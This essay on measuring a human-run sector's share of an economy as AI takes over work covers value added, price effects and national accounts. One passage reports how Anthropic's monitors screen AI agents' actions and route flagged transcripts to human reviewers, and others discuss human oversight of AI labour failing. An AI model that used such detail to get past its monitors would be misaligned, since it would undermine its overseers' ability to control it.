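# Measuring the weight of a human-run sector: spending, real output or control of resources

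## What is being measured and which activity counts as human-run

If AI systems come to run much of an economy, some activity will probably stay with people. Patients may want human nurses, the law may require human judges, and some buyers will pay extra for a chair made by a person. A human-run sector is the activity in which people do the work and make the operating decisions, whoever owns it. Even if law, custom or taste protects such a sector and it keeps growing, its share of the economy can shrink. If it grows from 100 to 150 while the economy grows from 1,000 to 3,000, its share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

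How much weight the human-run sector still has depends on the measure. Possible measures include spending, the quantity of goods and services the sector produces, the electricity and land it uses, and its share of new investment and of military capacity. In the same economy and the same year, the sector can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

A small version of the problem exists already at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Fortune (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. A fifth of eight is 1.6. If people wrote nearly all the code before 2025, an engineer today may be writing up to 1.6 times as much by hand as back then, while the human share has gone from nearly everything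 to under a fifth. (Code volume is a crude yardstick for work, and both numbers are rough.)

### Why the share might matter

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, while firms needed staff and customers with wages to spend. People also steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they think the institutions' dependence on people may matter more and is easy to overlook because it has always been there. That dependence disappears once machines can replace people in most roles. One outcome they describe is "relative disempowerment", in which people keep or even increase their wealth and growth looks healthy, but people's part in economic decisions shrinks. To detect this, they call for measuring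 AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP) separately from both labour and capital. They also call for measures of human control over economic decisions, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised.

National accountants divide income between labour and capital. An AI system is paid no wage, so the income it generates goes to its owner as profit and is counted under capital. In the labour and capital figures, a firm that replaces its planning department with AI therefore looks much like a firm that bought a faster loom, even though the AI takes over decisions and the loom does not. A separate category for AI would distinguish the two cases. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP", an estimate of the value added associated with AI computation, is one attempt at such a category.

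Kulveit and colleagues do not quantify the danger. They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP and pay for labour about 60 percent, which shows how much people take part now, but they leave the thresholds at which human influence would fail as a research question. Their argument rests on dependence, meaning how badly the economy and the state would do without people. A share is a proxy for that, and its usefulness depends heavily on which share is chosen and what it includes.

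### Value added, prices and shares

Value added is what a producer sells minus the inputs it buys from other producers. Suppose a farmer who buys no inputs sells wheat to a miller for 20. The miller sells flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells bread to households for 100. Adding up the sales gives 170 and counts the wheat three times. Value added is 20 for the farmer, 30 for the miller and 50 for the baker, which adds up to 100, the amount households spent on bread. GDP is the sum of value added over all the producers in a country. It also equals final spending, which is spending on things that no other producer uses up in the same period (household purchases, government services, investment and exports, less imports).

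Final spending and value added always give the same total, but they can divide it differently among producers. The baker accounts for all 100 of final spending but half of value added.

A nominal figure uses the prices of the year it describes. A real figure uses the prices of a fixed year, so it changes only when quantity or quality changes. If a barber gives 1,000 haircuts a year and the price rises from 10 to 20 over ten years, nominal output rises from 10,000 to 20,000. Real output, measured at the first year's prices, stays at 10,000 because the barber cuts as much hair as before. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing nominal output by a price index, called a deflator. In this example the price has doubled, so they divide 20,000 by 2.

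A relative price is the price of one thing in units of another. If the price of a haircut rises from 10 to 20 over ten years while the price of a phone falls from 200 to 100, the haircut's price doubles in money but quadruples in phones, from a twentieth of a phone to a fifth.

A share is a part divided by the whole, with both valued at the same prices. A nominal share uses each year's own prices, and a real output share uses the prices of one fixed year. If all prices moved in the same proportion, the two shares would be equal. They differ when relative prices change, as happens when a technology makes some things very cheap and leaves other prices unchanged.

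### Who works, who decides, who owns

A measurer first has to sort activity into human-run and AI-run, and there are at least three ways to do it. A work test classifies activity by who carries out the tasks. A decision test classifies it by who decides what to make, how to make it, what to charge and whom to hire. An ownership test classifies it by who is entitled to the result.

Whether a firm counts as human-run can depend on whether the test is who does the work, who makes the decisions or who owns it. In one hypothetical haulage firm, human drivers and mechanics do nearly all the work, while an AI system accepts the orders, sets the prices, plans the routes, hires the drivers and decides when to replace a lorry. One family owns the firm and collects the profit. This firm is human-run by the work and ownership tests but AI-run by the decision test. If the family buys self-driving lorries,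 lets the drivers go and puts a daughter in charge of orders, prices and routes, the firm becomes AI-run by the work test and human-run by the decision test, and it remains human-run by the ownership test.

A measure based on ownership would also have stayed the same if the family had automated the daughter's job. Nearly every firm today ultimately belongs to people, through shares, pension funds or a state, so an economy without a single human worker or manager could still count as 100 percent human-run. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves, in which case ownership would begin to distinguish human-run activity from the rest. The participation argument is about labour and thought that institutions cannot do without, and owning shares provides neither. Whether ownership is enough for people to keep influence is a separate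 and disputed question.

A sector therefore counts as human-run if people do the work and make the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it. In an AI-run sector, AI systems do both. Most of today's AI industry is not AI-run by this definition, since people design the chips, build the data centres and run the companies.

The definition leaves a middle category that belongs to neither side, and both versions of the haulage firm fall into it. A measurer can report the middle separately or split each firm by some rule, such as counting wages as the human part. Assigning the middle to one side without saying so would be misleading, because it may be most of the economy for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, and most of the hard cases are in this middle.

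The decision test is also hard to apply because decisions are made at several levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees move up through them. A new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach alone. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI system could take over the lower levels completely while people keep the top one. Whether people then still "take the operating decisions" depends on which levels the measurer counts as operating decisions.

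A manager who approves every proposal from an AI system is formally the one who decides, but the manager may agree with all of them or may have stopped reading them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that close oversight of AI labour will often fail because the work is too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. An organisation chart would not show whether oversight had failed. How often the manager changes or refuses a proposal would be better evidence of who is deciding, though still not conclusive.

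### The hospital that is worth 100 or 40

Even once it is settled which producers count as human-run, a human-run producer can buy much of what it sells from an AI-run one. For example, a human-run hospital might sell care for 100 and buy AI services for diagnosis, scheduling and drug selection for 60. The human-run sector then counts for 100 by spending, since that is what patients paid the hospital, but 40 by value added.

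Spending can also understate the human-run share. An AI-run restaurant that sells meals for 100 and buys the ingredients from human-run farms for 90 counts as 100 of AI-run activity by spending, but only 10 by value added. Value added fits the participation argument better because it counts everyone who contributed, not only the last seller.

Value added also has weaknesses, some of which come from accounting rules unrelated to who works or decides. Suppose the hospital and its AI supplier are the only producers in the country, and the supplier buys no inputs. If the supplier were abroad instead, its 60 would be an import and drop out of the country's GDP, and the remaining 40 would all be human-run. Or suppose the hospital replaces a service costing 60 a year with a two-year software licence, for which it pays 60 once. *Chapter 22*, the United Nations' draft of the new international rules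 for digital products, classes a licence of more than a year as an asset of the user, but mostly classes cloud services as inputs used up in production. The hospital would therefore no longer subtract the 60 from its output, and the licence would enter GDP as investment.

| How the hospital gets its AI | Hospital's value added | AI supplier's value added in the country | GDP | Human-run share of value added |
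|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly service, supplier at home | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Yearly service, supplier abroad | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Two-year licence from home, year of purchase | 100 | 60 | 160 | 62.5% |
| Two-year licence from home, following year | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Patients spend 100 on care in every row, and the same software does the same diagnoses in every row. The human-run share goes from 40 percent to 100 percent anyway. (Value added here is gross, before any deduction for the ageing of the licence. Taking off 30 a year would lower the hospital's figure in the last two rows, but the final share would still be 100 percent, because the supplier sold nothing that year.)

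A country's human-run share of GDP needs to be reported alongside a figure for imported AI services, because otherwise a country that bought all its AI from abroad could report an entirely human-run economy. The measure also needs some way to spread long-lived software over the years it is used.

### How statisticians draw the line now

National statistical offices follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI* reports that the UN Statistical Commission unanimously adopted the system's sixth revision, the 2025 edition, in March 2025. The revision covers AI for the first time, as a product. The draft chapter classifies AI systems as a special type of software, and its drafters encourage offices to report them as an "of which" item, a separate line under the software total. That line excludes AI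 built into a machine, so a surgical robot counts as equipment, whatever software controls it. The data used to train a system also gets a separate entry in most cases.

The national accounts value AI like other software. They record purchased AI at its market price and AI that a firm builds for its own use at the cost of building it, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. If a retailer spends 5 million on a system, the accounts record 5 million of software whether the system runs all purchasing, pricing and staffing or only sorts the post.

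The UK still compiles GDP under the 2008 edition, which does not mention AI explicitly. Its Office for National Statistics (ONS) is preparing a thematic account, a set of tables that regroups information on one subject while staying consistent with the core national accounts. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which ONS last revised on 21 September 2026 and labels as not official statistics, identifies several categories of product relevant to AI and gives reasons for each. ONS acknowledges that existing statistics are currently too coarse to isolate AI's effect on the economy. The problems it still has to solve include residency (which country an AI activity belongs to) and economic ownership (who, in economic substance, owns the assets behind it), which are the problems that changed the hospital's share in the table above.

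Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, explain why the hospital's 60 would be hard to find. Business surveys group purchases of AI services with other software services, in classifications too broad to separate them. Much AI also comes built into office programs, search engines and coding tools, and isn't listed separately on invoices. Firms do report in surveys whether they use AI. In the two British surveys that Coyle and Poquiz compare, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing it. But a firm that uses AI to summarise emails gives the same answer as one that has handed its purchasing department over to AI.

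Coyle and Poquiz also object that even better data on purchases can miss a change in how production is organized. If input-output tables, which trace what industries buy from each other, had existed when steam engines arrived, they would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out but missed the factory system, which was the real change. To see it, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

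The same goes for human-run and AI-run activity. The new rules and the UK account classify products, but the boundary here depends on how a product is made. In a product-based account, a data centre that people designed, built and manage would count as AI activity, while a call centre where AI systems answer every call and write the rota would still count as a call centre. An "AI share" built this way would usefully measure the market for AI products, but not the share of the economy that AI systems run.

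### One attempt to count who leads the work

Evidence on who does the work and who directs it is scarce, and the most detailed public example covers part of one company. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people can oversee AI agents and where the company's computing power goes.

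The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI made a finer list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone and rated each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of the work under close direction. At 4, it "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. At 5, it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

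Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, on this scale, Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which is consistent with a share that had just begun to rise.) More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaboration level or above. None of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

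Under the definitions above, the AI-run part of Anthropic's research is zero, because a person still supervises and approves the work even where Claude leads. The human-run part, where AI at most assists, is under 10 percent, and the rest falls between the two. Anthropic is one company and surely among the heaviest users of AI, so these proportions are weak evidence about the wider economy. They do show that almost all activity can fall into the middle category before any of it meets a strict definition of AI-run.

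The 26 percent figure is tentative for several reasons. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so work that leaves little written trace may be under-counted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges that laboratories cannot yet compare their figures, because no standard method exists, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

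Redaction has also limited outside checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

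A deeper difficulty is choosing the unit to count. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A monitoring system screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer, though staff who supervise their own agents will see more than that. AI systems make practically all the decisions when each is counted separately, but people may still make most of the choices about which projects to pursue. The 26 percent lies between these because it counts work at a particular level of delegation, and counting at another level would give a different number from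 the same records.

Unlike value added, decisions have no prices to weight them by, so a decision share will always need a judgement about which decisions matter. That judgement should be reported with the number.

### A two-sector economy

The effect of the choice of measure alone is easier to see in an economy with no mixed cases. Suppose it has two sectors. In one, people provide care and they alone decide how to provide it; its output is H. In the other, AI systems make everything else and take every operating decision; its output is A. Neither sector buys from the other, there is no foreign trade, and households use up all the output in the year it is produced. Spending on each sector then equals its value added, and the difficulties in the hospital example do not arise.

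| | Quantity in year 1 | Price in year 1 | Quantity in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run care (H) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| AI-run output (A) | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

In year 1 households spend 200 in total, 100 on each sector, so each makes up half of the economy. In year 2 the carers look after as many patients as before, equally well, and none has lost their job, but the AI-run sector has grown a hundredfold.

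For any year, the share of care is

p<sub>H</sub> × H ÷ (p<sub>H</sub> × H + p<sub>A</sub> × A),

where p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>A</sub> are the prices of a unit of care and a unit of AI-run output. The quantities for year 2 are in the table. The prices are missing, and they depend on how much of A a household would give up for a unit of care once A has become a hundred times as plentiful.

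## Measuring the share of spending

Doubling every price in year 2 would leave care's nominal share unchanged, so only the relative price of care matters. If r stands for p<sub>H</sub> ÷ p<sub>A</sub>, the share is

r × H ÷ (r × H + A).

With 100 units of care and 10,000 units of AI-run output, this comes to r ÷ (r + 100). In year 1 the two prices were equal, so r was 1. Care keeps half of all spending in year 2 only if its relative price rises exactly a hundredfold. Its share grows if the relative price rises by more than that and shrinks if it rises by less.

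### Why care gets dearer when the carers change nothing

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow productivity growth take up more of it. In this pattern, called the Baumol effect, the relative price of the slow-growing activities rises, and often their nominal share does too. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas gives farming as the standard case. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Americans eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food.

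The effect usually works through wages. Ignoring materials and profit, suppose a barber gives 20 haircuts a day, a factory worker assembles one phone a day, and each earns 200 a day. A haircut then costs 10 and a phone costs 200. Over ten years the factory improves until one worker assembles four phones a day, and pay there doubles to 400, so a phone costs 100. Barbers could take factory jobs, so barbershops have to pay 400 as well. The barber still gives 20 haircuts a day, so each one now costs 20. The price of the haircut in the earlier example could rise this way from a twentieth of a phone to a fifth without any change in the barber's output.

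Whether haircuts also take a larger share of spending depends on how many more phones people buy. Suppose a town used to spend 10,000 a year on 1,000 haircuts and 10,000 on 50 phones. The price of a haircut then doubles, the price of a phone halves, and the town still buys 1,000 haircuts. If it also still buys 50 phones, haircuts take 20,000 out of 25,000, or 80 percent of spending. If it buys 200 phones, haircuts take half, as before. If it buys 400, haircuts take a third.

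In the two-sector economy, care becomes more expensive because households have a hundred times as much of everything else to offer for it, while the supply of care hasn't grown. The AI-run sector doesn't push up carers' pay by hiring them away, because it employs nobody.

### The same quantities, 99 percent or 9.1 percent

How far the price rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. If care becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI-run output, households buy σ percent less care relative to AI-run output.

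Aghion and colleagues write GDP as a combination of goods in which σ is the same at every price and quantity. For two goods with equal weights, the combination is

Y = (½H<sup>ρ</sup> + ½A<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Y is total output as households value it. Households get the most for their money when an extra unit of spending adds the same amount to Y in either sector. If it added more in care, they would move spending to care until the price rose. The relative price therefore settles at the ratio between what one more unit of care adds to Y and what one more unit of AI-run output adds:

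p<sub>H</sub> ÷ p<sub>A</sub> = (H ÷ A)<sup>ρ−1</sup> = (A ÷ H)<sup>1/σ</sup>.

Multiplying both sides by H ÷ A gives spending on care relative to spending on AI-run output, which is (A ÷ H)<sup>(1−σ)/σ</sup>. The share of care is then

s<sub>H</sub> = 1 ÷ (1 + (A ÷ H)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>).

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the share of care rises as A grows. When σ is above 1, the share falls. At exactly 1 the price and quantity changes cancel and the share never moves. (Y has to be calculated as a limit in that case, and comes out as the square root of H × A.)

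In year 2, A ÷ H is 100:

| Elasticity (σ) | Relative price of care, year 1 = 1 | Nominal share of care | Total output Y, year 1 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4.6 million | 99.998% | 135 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 99.0% | 198 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.1% | 3,025 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the human-run sector's share of spending rises from half to nearly all, while at 2 it falls to less than a tenth. In both cases the carers look after the same number of patients equally well, and the AI systems produce the same 10,000 units. The only difference is how willing households are to take more AI-run output instead of care.

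Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between the tasks that make up production at 0.3. They defend the choice with estimates of how readily firms substitute capital for labour, which run from about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, this elasticity should be higher than the one between tasks. Those estimates describe firms choosing inputs, so they are only a loose guide to how a household chooses between nursing and other things. A patient recovering from surgery won't accept a second car instead of a nurse, so a low elasticity seems plausible as long as AI systems make cars but don't provide nursing. A good robot nurse could raise it a great deal. Holding σ constant while one quantity grows a hundredfold is also a strong assumption, because nobody has observed how buyers choose when quantities are so far from today's.

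The choice also matters for growth forecasts. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project AI's effects on 65 US industries. They find that the Baumol effect holds back total productivity growth only slightly if buyers substitute readily enough between industries' products, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries.

### Income, and the value of a little more

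The nominal share measures the care sector's share of total income. Household spending on care is the sector's revenue, and because neither sector buys from the other, it is also the sector's income. If carers keep all of it and everyone divides their budget in the same way, carers can buy 99 percent of all care and 99 percent of all AI-run output at an elasticity of 0.5, and 9.1 percent of each at an elasticity of 2. The smaller share does not make them poor, because they can buy about 909 units of AI-run output in year 2, up from 50 in year 1, although they can afford much less care than before. Official guidance favours shares at current prices, which are clearly the right ones for comparing incomes within a year.

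However, a sector's income does not necessarily go to the people who work in it. A human-run sector may have outside owners, including people who made their money from AI. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1 percent of US GDP and the sector's wage bill at less than 0.6 percent, so nearly half of the sector's value added goes to something other than wages.

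A price also reflects the value of the last unit bought, so it can mislead when used to value the whole quantity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a unit of care in year 2 trades for 10,000 units of AI-run output. At that price, 100 units of care are worth a million units of AI-run output, but only 10,000 exist. The carers could never trade all their care for a million units of anything, because the price of care would collapse long before they had sold it all.

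For small changes, though, the price of the last unit is the right measure. One more unit of care is a 1 percent increase in care. It is worth 10,000 in an economy whose total spending is 1,010,000 (measured in units of AI-run output), so it raises total output by 0.99 percent, which is 1 percent times the sector's share of spending. At an elasticity of 2, the extra unit is worth 10 in an economy whose total spending is 11,000, so it raises total output by 0.09 percent.

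The economist Charles Hulten proved the general version in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, if a sector becomes slightly more productive in an efficient economy, total output rises by the productivity gain times the sector's sales divided by GDP. When producers buy from each other, the weight uses sales rather than value added. The hospital in the earlier example sold care for 100 in a country with a GDP of 100, after buying AI services for 60 from a domestic supplier. If the hospital provides 1 percent more care with the same staff and AI services, GDP rises by 1 percent, although the hospital's own value added is only 40. If the AI supplier becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by 0.6 percent. The two weights add up to 160 percent because the supplier's output counts in both its own sales and the price of the care.

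The theorem assumes that prices reflect what the last unit is worth to buyers, so it is less reliable when there are monopolies or the state sets prices. Official growth figures use similar weights. According to Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, measured real GDP growth is the average growth of the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending at the time. These weights count only final spending, so they add up to 100 percent. In the hospital example, care has all of the weight and the AI services have none. In the two-sector economy, where neither sector buys from the other, Hulten's weights and the official ones are the same.

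Those weights can change quickly. In year 1 the AI-run sector accounts for half of spending, so 1 percent more of its output adds half a percent to the total. If that weight had stayed at half, a hundredfold increase in the sector's output would have multiplied total output by ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output less than doubles, because each additional unit from the sector is worth less than the one before. By year 2 the sector's weight is under 1 percent.

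### Infinite software and cheap computers

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the spending share to argue that AI's effect on growth may come slowly. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and he says that if an unlimited amount of it were free, "we'd be just 2% richer". Production needs many different tasks, and the other tasks, which Jones calls weak links, would still limit what the economy can make.

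A 2 percent gain from a sector with a 2 percent share looks like Hulten's theorem, but an infinite increase is about as far from a small change as one can get. The match comes from a particular elasticity. Jones and Tonetti derive the gain from making a sector's output infinite as

(1 ÷ (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>,

where s is the sector's share of spending before the change and the result is the new total output divided by the old. With s at 2 percent and σ at 0.5, total output rises by about 2 percent. At σ of 0.25 it rises by about 0.7 percent, and at 0.75 by about 6 percent. At 1 or above there is no limit to the gain, however small the sector was to begin with. Jones's one-line version leaves the elasticity out.

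The same formula with a larger share shows how much the elasticity matters. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI performs half of all paid human work, equal to about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. Total output then rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, but more than triples if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises the published version of Jones's essay, adds that even free software would not create more land or natural resources.

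The two-sector economy behaves the same way. In year 2, at an elasticity of 0.5, the AI-run sector's share is 0.99 percent, and making its output infinite would raise total output only from 198 to 200. If the elasticity is known to be below 1, a tiny nominal share for AI would therefore be good evidence that more of the same AI output adds little. Both calculations also assume that the list of things software or AI can do stays fixed.

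Jones's evidence that the elasticity is low comes partly from computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income that pays for the use of computers rose from around 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones estimates that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s. Prices fell so fast that businesses now devote a smaller share of their income to far more computing, which is what would happen if the elasticity were below 1.

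The level of the series depends on the denominator. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) show computers as a share of total GDP, on a scale that runs only from 2 to 3.2 percent. The 3.0 percent figure comes from a 2024 data release, so it leaves out the most recent investment in AI. The share of income measures what businesses pay for computing at the current price, so it can fall even if they couldn't manage with fewer computers.

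### When the state sets the pay

National accountants value most output at the price buyers pay. A state school usually charges no fee, so they add up what it costs to run the school, mainly pay, purchased goods and services, and the wear on buildings and equipment. Once they subtract the purchases, the school's value added is mostly its wage bill. They value much public health care, policing and administration the same way, and these are large parts of what people might want humans to keep running.

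Suppose the state in the two-sector economy takes over care, provides it free and pays the carers from a tax on the AI-run sector. In year 2, AI-run output sells for 10,000, at a price of 1 per unit. If the state pays carers 1 per unit of care, care counts as 100 out of a GDP of 10,100, or 1 percent. If it raises their pay to 25 per unit, care counts as 2,500 out of 12,500, or 20 percent. Patients get the same care in both cases. The elasticity of substitution no longer affects care's share, because nobody is choosing between care and other goods at a price.

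As a measure of income, 20 percent is correct, and the carers can buy more than before. But the rise from 1 to 20 percent does not mean that the human-run sector has become more independent, because all of the carers' pay still comes from a tax on the AI-run sector. That tax now takes a quarter of the AI-run sector's revenue instead of a hundredth, and if the state becomes unable or unwilling to collect it, the carers will lose their share.

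Valuation at cost also makes it impossible to tell whether people are getting more care or just more expensive care. If the state dismissed half of the carers and doubled the pay of the rest, the nominal share would stay the same. (Unpaid care within families doesn't count towards GDP, so moving it into a state nursery raises the human-run share even if the children get no more attention.) Analysts can reduce the problem by reporting state-funded services separately from those that buyers pay for, and by giving the numbers of staff and people served alongside the spending.

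### Scarcity that may not last

When care takes 99 percent of spending, it is because care is scarce compared with everything else and AI systems can't provide it. Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects. As machines produce more of the goods they already make, those goods get cheaper and take a smaller share of total spending, but the share spent on machine-made goods rises again as machines take over more kinds of goods. In one path they calculate, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and labour still earns about two thirds of all income even as the range of tasks left to people shrinks towards nothing.

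Jones and Tonetti estimate how much the second force has mattered by asking what would have happened in the US if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. By 2023 capital's share of private business income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with the actual 42 percent. At least 87 percent of the period's productivity growth would also have been lost, so labour would have earned almost all the income in a much smaller economy. The estimate is rough because the draft is preliminary, an AI model judged which tasks machines had taken over in each decade (Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic"), and the 87 percent drops to 57 if the elasticity is 0.1. Still, it suggests that the falling income share of computers is a poor guide to AI if AI keeps moving into new tasks.

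Imas expects spending to move towards people anyway. His "relational sector" is the part of the economy where buyers pay partly for a human's involvement, and he includes nurses, teachers, therapists and hospitality staff in it. His main argument is about income, which the constant-elasticity formula ignores by assuming that rich and poor households divide their budgets in the same way. Imas cites an estimate that over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors came from people getting richer and wanting different things, and he notes that rich households today spend disproportionately on in-person dining, entertainment and education. Trammell replies below the essay that the rich have always spent more on human performers and that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet the share spent on performers is still close to zero because people invented other things to buy.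 Imas objects that performers are too narrow a test, because the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million people in the US.

Trammell's Forethought essay contains a formula that shows how much new inventions can matter. It gives a person's satisfaction as

N × (1 − e<sup>−K/N</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L the quantity of human-made ones, and N the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide. Keep L at 1 throughout. If K and N are also 1, buyers spend half of their money on human-made goods. If K rises to 10 and N stays at 1, buyers have more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, and human-made goods take 99.9 percent of spending. If N rises to 10 as well, because inventors have come up with things that no quantity of the old goods could replace, human-made goods take 9.1 percent. The quantities are the same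 in the last two cases.

Soft drinks are a small real example. According to the Forethought essay, the original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its maker could limit the supply, but other companies kept inventing new drinks. On the other side, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that live music is everywhere after 130 years of recordings, and that amateurish performers as well as stars find audiences. This is good evidence that people will keep wanting human musicians, but weaker evidence about their share of spending, since even the whole arts and recreation sector is only about 1 percent of US GDP.

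Care and teaching are harder to judge from history. Both take a much larger share of spending than they did a century ago, which seems to favour Imas, but during that time people had to hire humans because machines couldn't do the work. So far, only small experiments offer evidence of how much more people would pay for a human nurse when a machine nurses equally well. In one that Imas describes, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-generated ones by 21 percent. A patient choosing a nurse may care much more or much less about having a human do the work than someone buying a print.

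## Measuring the share of real output

At an elasticity of 0.5, care's share of spending in the two-sector economy rises from 50 to 99 percent. The carers look after no more patients than before, so the whole rise comes from the price of care. A real output share holds prices fixed and lets only the quantities change. Patients and AI-run goods have no common unit, so to add them up, a statistician has to put a price on each and choose which year's prices to use.

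### Three answers from one set of quantities

A unit of care trades for 1 unit of AI-run output in year 1 and for 10,000 in year 2. A statistician can value the output of both years at either set of prices:

| Care's share of total output | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At each year's own prices (the nominal share) | 50% | 99.0% |
| At year-1 prices | 50% | 1.0% |
| At year-2 prices | 99.99% | 99.0% |

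At year-1 prices, care makes up 100 of the 10,100 produced in year 2. At year-2 prices, it already made up 1,000,000 of the 1,000,100 produced in year 1, before the AI-run sector had grown. So the human-run sector has either nearly disappeared or hardly changed, depending on which year's prices are used. Both calculations correctly value the same quantities at constant prices.

Both real shares imply the same proportional fall in care relative to AI-run output. The ratio of the two falls from 1 to 0.01 at year-1 prices and from 10,000 to 100 at year-2 prices. Any fixed prices would give this hundredfold fall, because AI-run output grew a hundredfold while care stayed the same. The choice of prices affects only the ratio's starting level. Someone who only wants to know how far one sector has outgrown the other can therefore compare the growth of the two quantities without using prices.

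Year-1 prices have another odd property, which is that they put care at 1 percent in year 2 whatever the elasticity. They date from before AI-run output became plentiful, so they carry no information about how much households want more of it. An economy whose households would give up 10,000 units of AI-run output for one more unit of care gets the same 1 percent as an economy whose households would give up only 10. (In the second economy, where the elasticity is 2, the share at year-2 prices falls from 90.9 to 9.1 percent.)

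### US growth in 1998, at four sets of prices

Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, calculated real GDP by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, applied that method to the year 1998 with several different base years:

| Prices of | Real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
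| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The figure of 37 percent for US economic growth in 1998 is far too high because it relies on prices from an early base year. Buyers tend to buy much more of whatever is getting cheaper, so quantities usually grow fastest for products with falling prices. An early base year values those products at their old, high prices and gives their growth a huge weight. Computers are the extreme case, especially since BEA began adjusting their prices for quality in the mid-1980s. Under that adjustment, a machine with twice the power at the same price counts as a large price cut. Whelan thinks his numbers understate the problem, because he used broader product categories than BEA does.

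Real shares also depend on which year's prices are used. In 1998 information-processing equipment made up 34 percent of what American businesses spent on equipment. Whelan puts its share of real equipment investment that year at 48 percent in 1992 prices and 85 percent in 1960 prices, and considers neither figure particularly meaningful. He asks why anyone should care what output would have been worth if all prices had stayed at their level in some particular year. The 85 percent figure values the computers bought in 1998 at 1960 prices, but businesses would not have bought that many at those prices.

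BEA used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every five years, which made growth rates more accurate for recent years but less accurate for earlier decades. In the slides *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*, BEA official Moulton (2003) calls the resulting revisions a "rewrite" of economic history and asks whether 1996 prices for defence equipment are the right way to measure the US economy of the 1940s.

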